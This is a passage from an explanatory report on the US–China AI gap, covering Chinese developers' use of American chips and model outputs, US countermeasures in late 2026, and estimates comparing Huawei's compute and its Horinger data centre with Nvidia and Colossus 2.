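Other Chinese developers may be more exposed. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentator's summary of press reports, describes three American resources that helped them to stay close: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and the output of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American labs moved against all three. Parekh expects the American lead of three to six months to grow to nine. That is a guess, but if Chinese developers came within three months partly by using American chips and models, Kimi's short lag doesn't show that they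 could keep up without them.

### Total compute

The United States leads China by far more in hardware than in models. Christopher Thomas of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Boao Forum in March 2024 that the United States dominated computing, with China "a very distant second", according to the South China Morning Post. Somala and Bye multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and estimated that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

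Large data centres show the same imbalance. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. It is one of China's largest AI sites, with up to 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment. They estimated that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. A training run that took a week on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 weeks at Horinger, if both used their chips equally well. Chinese developers can also use other sites, so this isn't a comparison of the two countries' total compute. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger, on current plans, to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.
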